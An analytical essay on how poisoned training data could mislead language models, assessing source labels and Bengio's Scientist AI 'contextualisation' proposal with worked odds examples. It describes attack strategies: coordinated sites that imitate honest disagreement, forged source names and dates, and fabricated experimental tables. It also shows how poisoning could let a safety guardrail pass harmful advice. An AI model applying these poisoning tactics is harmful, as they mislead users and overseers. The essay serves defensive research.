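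In this setting, a "reliable" source is one that helps the model predict the rest of the training text. Reliability in this sense matches truth only if the rest of the text is accurate. Suppose the owner of the twenty planted sites also publishes questions and answers, forum posts and summaries that agree with the sites. The sites would then help the model predict other documents, and the model might learn to trust them more. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could poison a model by providing seemingly consistent support.

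### Source labels in pretraining

Ordinary web text has no reliability tags. *The SMeL Test* (2025) argues that language models learn from documents without information about their origin, so they must tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. One remedy is to put a label at the start of each document, which developers already do for other reasons. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large released model, describes labels giving each document's type, language, subject and source, which the developers added to make training more efficient. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels let a model reach with 60 billion tokens the performance that normally took 100 billion, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference.

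Li, Cai and Shen (2026) tested in *KoCo* whether labels also affect truthfulness. They continued training a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 8 billion tokens of web text. Another language model wrote a label for the start of each document, giving the document's source, the kind of content and how long the information would stay valid. Training penalized errors only on the document, so the model learned to use the label but not to predict it.

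They then tested the model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The table shows the model's scores with different labels in front of the questions.

| Label before the question | TruthfulQA score |
|---|---|
| Personal post on x.com, opinion, short-lived | 34.75 |
| Reddit discussion, short-lived | 35.35 |
| None | 36.61 |
| Official documents, instructional, long-term | 37.89 |
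| Official FAQ, instructional, long-term | 40.39 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the model learned which kinds of source are factually reliable. The scores are consistent with this, but each label changed the source, the content and the expected lifetime together, so the comparison does not separate their effects. The best label may also have worked partly because an FAQ, like the test, consists of questions and answers. A model trained and tested without source labels scored 36.32, close to the full version's 36.61. Training with source labels therefore did little for truthfulness by default, and any benefit depends on someone choosing a good label when asking the question.

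The labels describe where a document came from, not whether it is accurate. The model can learn which origins go with accurate claims only by comparing documents with one another. If official sources in some country repeat a falsehood, prompting the model with a label for official sources could make it more likely to repeat that falsehood.

### Many sources at once

Most of these experiments presented one source at a time, or two that differed, whereas a campaign succeeds by making many sources agree. In the closest test of this, *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting information from invented sources. The models preferred governments and newspapers to individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from less credible sources could reverse this preference. Schuster and colleagues propose a correction that reduced the effect of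 repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

Repetition should add weight to a claim when the sources are independent. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models do not simply count messages as independent votes, because the effect of each message depends on what the model already believes. This does not protect them from coordinated sources. An answer was more persuasive when the model already leaned toward it, and outside sources that repeated a model's characteristic errors spread them especially easily. If a campaign's articles have entered both the training data and the search results, the model may treat the search results as confirmation of what it learned in training.

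None of these studies tested whether a model discounts agreement when it learns that the sources are connected. An experimenter could adapt the example of the twenty linked sites by giving a model the same twenty reports of "toxic", once from sites with separate owners and once from sites with a single owner. A model that takes ownership into account should shift much less toward "toxic" in the second case, as the learner that allowed for a campaign did. Source labels like those in *KoCo* would not reveal shared ownership, because twenty sites with one owner can have twenty different domain names.

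## Recording claims as claims: the Scientist AI proposal

*KoCo* labeled documents with their sources, but the model still learned to predict the documents themselves. Scientist AI would instead replace a bare sentence in the training data, such as "the compound is toxic", with the statement that a certain website published that sentence on a certain date. This statement is true even if the compound is harmless.

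Bengio and colleagues call this step *contextualisation*. *The Scientist AI*, an overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, illustrates it with the ancient astronomer Ptolemy. The Sun does not revolve around the Earth, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote that it does. The overview comes from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system.

### Two kinds of record

The design's central network, the Predictor, handles only statements that are either true or false. "Hello!" is neither, so software would rewrite it as the statement "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'". The software marks every record as either a *communication act* or a *factual observation*. A communication act records that a named source said something, with the venue and date. A factual observation records a directly measured value, the output of a computation that someone ran, or a proven statement. Most text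 becomes a communication act by default.

In the paper's example, the Flat Earth Society explains why things fall by claiming in its FAQ that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The Predictor would learn only that the Society made this claim in 2025. It would assign a separate posterior probability to the claim being true, which Bengio and colleagues expect to be negligible because the claim does not fit the rest of the data. For example, measured gravity is about half a percent stronger at the poles than at the equator, but it would be the same everywhere on a flat Earth accelerating upward as a single body.

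### How a claim becomes evidence

The truth of the claim is a *latent variable*, which the learner never observes and must infer from its records. A second component, the Explainer, proposes latent variables that might explain a record, and the Predictor gives each a probability. When the record is that someone claimed X, the Explainer must propose "X is true" and can add others, such as "the author wants to sell a rival product".

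This rule matters most for subjects such as history and psychology, where nearly all the data are things that people said. Without it, the Predictor could learn to forecast what people will say without ever estimating whether they are right. The rule makes the Predictor estimate the probability that each claim is true, and a user can later ask for that probability directly.

Fornasiere and colleagues ask what would happen if someone flooded the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary model would learn to repeat it, and each new copy would make the problem worse. They write that the contextualised dataset "has no such issue", because each copy only teaches the model more about the people who say this. Bengio gave a similar account in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that a better explanation of many flat-Earth claims is that the people making them form a group with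 false beliefs.

That is correct once the learner has accepted this explanation. If the group's members would call the Earth flat whatever its shape, another statement from them that it is flat is equally probable under both theories and leaves the odds unchanged. But recording text as claims does not by itself lead the learner to this explanation. The learner in the fifty-report example already treated every report as a claim that could be wrong, but none of its theories included the possibility that someone had planted a report.

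Contextualisation therefore prevents the crudest failure, in which the learner treats a single false document as fact and eliminates the true theory. To avoid being misled by many false documents, the learner also needs good theories about why people write what they do.

### The claim of partial robustness

Bengio and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that their design will be partly robust to poisoning. It treats a planted document as evidence that some source produced it, and weighs the document's claims against other explanations. They add that this does not rule out attacks that systematically affect the training data, or attacks on the software that does the contextualising. Their formal results depend on several conditions, and bad data put most of those conditions in doubt.

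One condition is that the learner's theories include a correct one, which must also describe how the records came about. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is plausible because a theory can be anything that someone could write in natural language, mathematics or code. That includes the theory that a competitor owns twenty of the sites. But the prior gives higher probability to theories with shorter descriptions. If the true account of a campaign takes 40 bits more to state than the theory that all the sites are honest, its prior probability is about 10¹² times lower. If the two accounts also predict the same records, no amount of data will change that ratio.

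The data must also be informative, meaning that as the dataset grows, it reveals everything about the correct theory that observable facts could reveal. This condition concerns the limit of unlimited data, so it guarantees nothing about any particular corpus. Adding a million copies of one article to a dataset does not bring it closer to meeting the condition.

Bengio and colleagues also require that nobody has selected the data so that deploying the resulting posterior would have a particular effect. They think such selection would be difficult, especially with contextualisation, and very unlikely to happen by accident, but they leave deliberate attacks out of their analysis. Someone who plants documents to make a model recommend a product is attempting this kind of selection. The formal guarantees therefore do not cover the poisoning that the method is expected to resist.

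The framework can at least accommodate a theory of selection. For each record, it includes a variable for which statement the collector picked up. A learner could use this variable to estimate the probability that someone would show it these particular reports, which the policy makers in the tobacco simulation never did.

The last condition is that facts about the world, rather than other people's statements, explain most of what people say. Bengio and colleagues argue that beliefs generally have causes in the world, and that one fact, such as a compound having a certain property, can account for many statements at once. The argument is reasonable, but it does not determine which fact will explain the statements. "The compound is toxic" and "a competitor pays these sites" are both facts about the world, and either would explain twenty reports of "toxic".

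### Safe according to the posterior

Even if every condition holds, the guarantees compare the Predictor with the exact posterior, not with the truth, and Bengio and colleagues accept that the two can differ. This also affects their safety theorem, which uses the posterior to define danger. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the posterior log odds of harm by more than a set amount.

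Suppose planted reports have led the posterior to favour the theory that a toxic compound is harmless. By this measure, advice to use the compound hardly raises the odds of harm, so a Predictor that gives the advice does not count as dangerous. The paper excludes harm from honest mistakes due to a lack of data from its scope. It also leaves open whether the posterior will reflect the relevant hazards.

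The guardrail is also less cautious than the one in the 2024 paper, which used the highest estimate of the probability of harm from any plausible theory. The newer guardrail uses the Predictor's estimate, which approximates an average over all theories. A true theory with a posterior of one in a million can add at most one in a million to that average, which matters only if the estimate would otherwise be even lower.

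### Forged or missing metadata

A communication act is a true record only if the named source made the statement. The formal model treats every record as true, even when the source's name is forged. Suppose an attacker publishes a page under the name of a respected laboratory, and the software records that this laboratory called the compound toxic. The posterior then gives zero probability to every theory in which the laboratory didn't say this, including the true one.

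If the laboratory is right 95% of the time, each forged report multiplies the odds on "toxic" by 19. A learner could protect itself by allowing for forgery. If it assumed that 10% of pages bearing the laboratory's name are forgeries that always say "toxic", the factor would be

(0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1) = 6.6

and at a forgery rate of 50% it would be 1.9. To make this possible, the software would have to record only what it observed, namely that on a certain day it downloaded a page bearing the laboratory's name from a certain address. The name on the page would then be one more claim that might be false.

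Bengio partly accepts this. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, an audience member raised the risk of poisoning, and Bengio replied that developers must secure the pipeline and make sure that a page really comes from the website it appears to come from. That would stop an attacker from passing off a fake copy of a site as the original, but the operators of a genuine site could still lie about who wrote an article.

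False dates cause a different problem. Bengio and colleagues restrict the learner to theories in which a cause never has a later date than its effect. Suppose twenty sites copy an article from March 2026 but date their copies to 2024. The restriction rules out the true explanation, that the sites copied the article. The remaining explanations are that they all used an earlier source missing from the learner's data, or that they are independent.

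Missing information can be as harmful as false information. The required metadata (source, venue and date) do not show that one company owns twenty sites. In the earlier campaign example, the learner could identify the planted reports only because it knew about the shared owner.

### A false record in factual syntax

The learner treats communication acts as possibly false but factual observations as true. An attacker would therefore want a false record to be classified as a factual observation, and invented experimental data are an obvious candidate.

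Suppose someone fabricates a table showing that 12 of 20 rats died after receiving the harmless compound. Each rat would have a 5% chance of dying if the compound were harmless and a 60% chance if it were toxic. The probability of exactly 12 deaths is therefore about 2×10⁻¹¹ if the compound is harmless and 0.18 if it is toxic. If the software treats the table as a measurement, it multiplies the odds that the compound is toxic by about 9 billion.

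If the software records the table as a claim, the learner can allow for the possibility that the laboratory invented it. Suppose the learner assigns a 1% probability to invention, and that someone inventing results would produce this table with probability 0.18 whether or not the compound is toxic. The table then shifts the odds towards "toxic" by a factor of only about 100. The thirty honest reports had given odds of 7×10¹⁰ to 1 for "harmless", so that conclusion survives, whereas recording the table as a fact would have overturned it.

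| How the learner records invented tables | Factor per table | Odds after one table | Odds after two tables from different laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measurements | 9 billion | 8 to 1 for "harmless" | 1 billion to 1 for "toxic" |
| As claims, with a 1% chance of invention | 100 | 700 million to 1 for "harmless" | 7 million to 1 for "harmless" |

*Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tests this kind of attack. One author played the attacker and planted false datasets. Another played an honest scientist and independently wrote research requests for an AI agent with an unpoisoned model. The attack succeeds fully if the agent supports the false conclusion without mentioning any limitations. The paper warns that a trustworthy agent could lend such a conclusion undue legitimacy.

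Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contextualisation may introduce rare errors. They recommend checks that flag suspicious observations, and more uncertainty or abstention where safety is at stake. The exact posterior does not include that extra uncertainty, because it is computed as if every factual observation were certain. The designers would have to add it another way, such as by giving each measurement its own probability of being false.

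It is also unclear how strictly the proposal would separate the two categories. The paper limits factual observations to measurements, computations and proofs, yet its example of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun, a conclusion that astronomers drew from many measurements. In his talk, Bengio classed even the claims in scientific papers as communication acts. But in the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, suggested a quick prototype in which language models could compile the verified facts under some human oversight, starting with statements that 99.9% of people would accept. Bengio replied that this was exactly the plan. By that standard, a developer in 1950 could have entered the widely accepted but mistaken count of 48 human chromosomes as a verified fact.

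### A campaign that looks like independent witnesses

A campaign can succeed without any false records. If the planted sites are real, carry correct dates and have different registered owners, the records showing that each site published its report on the compound are true, and contextualisation has worked perfectly.

In the earlier example, the reports from twenty linked sites multiplied the odds on "toxic" by only 3.3, because their complete agreement suggested a campaign. A more careful attacker would have sixteen of the sites report "toxic" and four report "harmless", as honest laboratories would if the compound were toxic. The learner in that example considers only campaigns whose members all agree, so the four dissenting reports lead it to rule out a campaign. The "toxic" reports outnumber the others by twelve, so the twenty reports together now multiply the odds on "toxic" by 4¹²,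 or about 17 million.

With thirty honest reports, this still leaves odds of about 4,100 to 1 in favor of the truth. If the attacker doubles the campaign to forty sites in the same proportions, the odds become about 4,100 to 1 in favor of the falsehood.

A learner can limit the damage if its hypotheses include campaigns that imitate honest disagreement. Suppose it assigns a 1% probability to the forty sites being such a campaign, and assumes that a campaign would be equally likely to imitate honest reports on a toxic compound or on a harmless one. The sites' reports then multiply the odds on "toxic" by at most about 200, a limit that adding more sites would not raise, and the honest reports still easily outweigh them. So the Scientist AI approach could work here, provided that the Explainer generates this kind of campaign as a hypothesis and the learner has some reason to suspect these forty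 sites as a group.

If nothing in the metadata connects the sites, the learner has to rely on counting reports. Labelling the reports as claims does not change the counts, so the limit from the contamination models applies.

### An error that every honest source shares

The cytologists who reported 48 human chromosomes had no motive to deceive, and their papers carried correct names and dates. A very simple explanation for three decades of papers would have been that humans have 48 chromosomes. The true explanation was longer because it also had to include the investigators' shared method and expectation, so a learner that prefers short explanations would probably have chosen 48.

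This would have been reasonable. If the learner knew that a field's standard method misleads the whole field 5% of the time, it should have given 48 odds of about 19 to 1, even though 48 was wrong. Recording the papers differently could not have fixed this, because they did not contain the information needed to correct the error.

Contextualisation could have made the error easier to correct. Suppose a count by the improved method favours the right number, 46, by 9 to 1. Two independent counts would then turn odds of 19 to 1 against 46 into odds of about 4 to 1 in its favour. A learner that had treated ten of the old papers as independent, each worth a factor of 9, would have needed to overturn odds of about 3.5 billion to 1.

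Recovery is also easier if the software stores raw measurements instead of conclusions. Millikan's timings of falling oil drops could have stayed in the data as facts after physicists corrected the viscosity of air, and the learner could have recalculated the electron's charge from them. If the software had recorded Millikan's value for the charge as a fact, it would have ruled out the correct value. The published definition permits "a directly measured value" without specifying how much calculation that value may involve.

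### What exists and what is only specified

Bengio and colleagues specify contextualisation as a list of requirements and say they do not provide a completed algorithm. They present no experiments on poisoned data. They include the assumption that facts will provide most of the explanation among the premises that should be tested in any real system.

Before the paper came out, Bengio told 80,000 Hours about a near-term plan for a "scrappy" first version. He said the mathematics would probably not apply to it, because it would not meet all the conditions. One cheap way to build it is to train an existing language model further on contextualised data, but the guarantees require training from scratch. In their overview, Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale.

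Slocum and colleagues put notices above their false documents, but these mostly failed to stop models from absorbing the claims. This is some reason for caution, though the result does not carry over directly. The Predictor would learn whether a source made a statement, and would also have to assign a probability to the claim itself, rather than learn to predict the text below a label.

Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether the Predictor distinguishes between a claim recorded as a fact and one recorded as something a person would say. A tester could ask about the same claim in both forms and check that the answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations. A Predictor could pass these tests and still be wrong about a poisoned topic. To measure robustness, researchers would have to poison a corpus, train one model on the ordinary version and another on the contextualised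 version, and compare their answers.

### Criticism and replies

The audience member who questioned Bengio about poisoning also warned that once attackers know developers sort text into facts and claims, they can target the sorting, and that much of the text comes from an internet full of falsehoods. Bengio answered that, besides securing the pipeline, developers would use the factual form only for data they know to be true. He also argued that many poisoning attacks work because current models confuse data with instructions. His design would treat instructions on a web page only as a record that someone wrote them. This addresses hidden commands well, but not false claims from sources that are who they appear to be.

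Bengio said the hardest part of the programme might be the meaning of the latent variables, which could drift during training. For example, the variable "the compound is toxic" might come to mean "most sources call the compound toxic". The Predictor would then answer a factual question with a summary of opinion, and contextualisation would have achieved very little. The same ambiguity arose earlier between harm that occurred and harm that someone recorded.

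The paper replies that a variable with the wrong meaning would fit the data worse. It would have to agree with measurements, translations and logical consequences as well as with what people say, and any special exceptions would make the theory longer. This argument is persuasive for subjects with plenty of measurements. It is weaker where nearly all the records are claims, because the wrong meaning may fit them as well as the right one. The design relies on measurements to help establish what its variables mean, so it offers the least protection on subjects with the fewest measurements.

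*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a system that only observes cannot work out what causes what. A correlation may reflect a cause, a common cause or a biased selection, and data alone do not show which. The same problem arises with bad data. If twenty sites agree that a compound is toxic, the compound may be toxic, the sites may have the same owner, or someone may have hidden the sites that disagreed.

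A commenter on the post replied that a learner can start from useful assumptions, such as that causes precede effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. But the second assumption fails in a corpus full of propaganda, and false dates undermine the first. Bengio and colleagues have a better reply to the related objection that the Predictor runs no experiments itself. The software around it can search for information and use tools, as long as every new document is contextualised first. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that a good predictor could estimate which experiment would be most informative. In the compound example, that would probably be a new test of the compound.

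Wiblin also reports critics' more general worries that the approach would be less technically solid in practice and may arrive too late to matter. *AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable, but treats the Predictor as one part of a larger system that also includes "partially independent controls". How well such a control guards against bad data depends on where its evidence comes from. Another model trained on the same corpus would probably share the Predictor's mistakes about the compound, while a laboratory that tests the compound itself would not.
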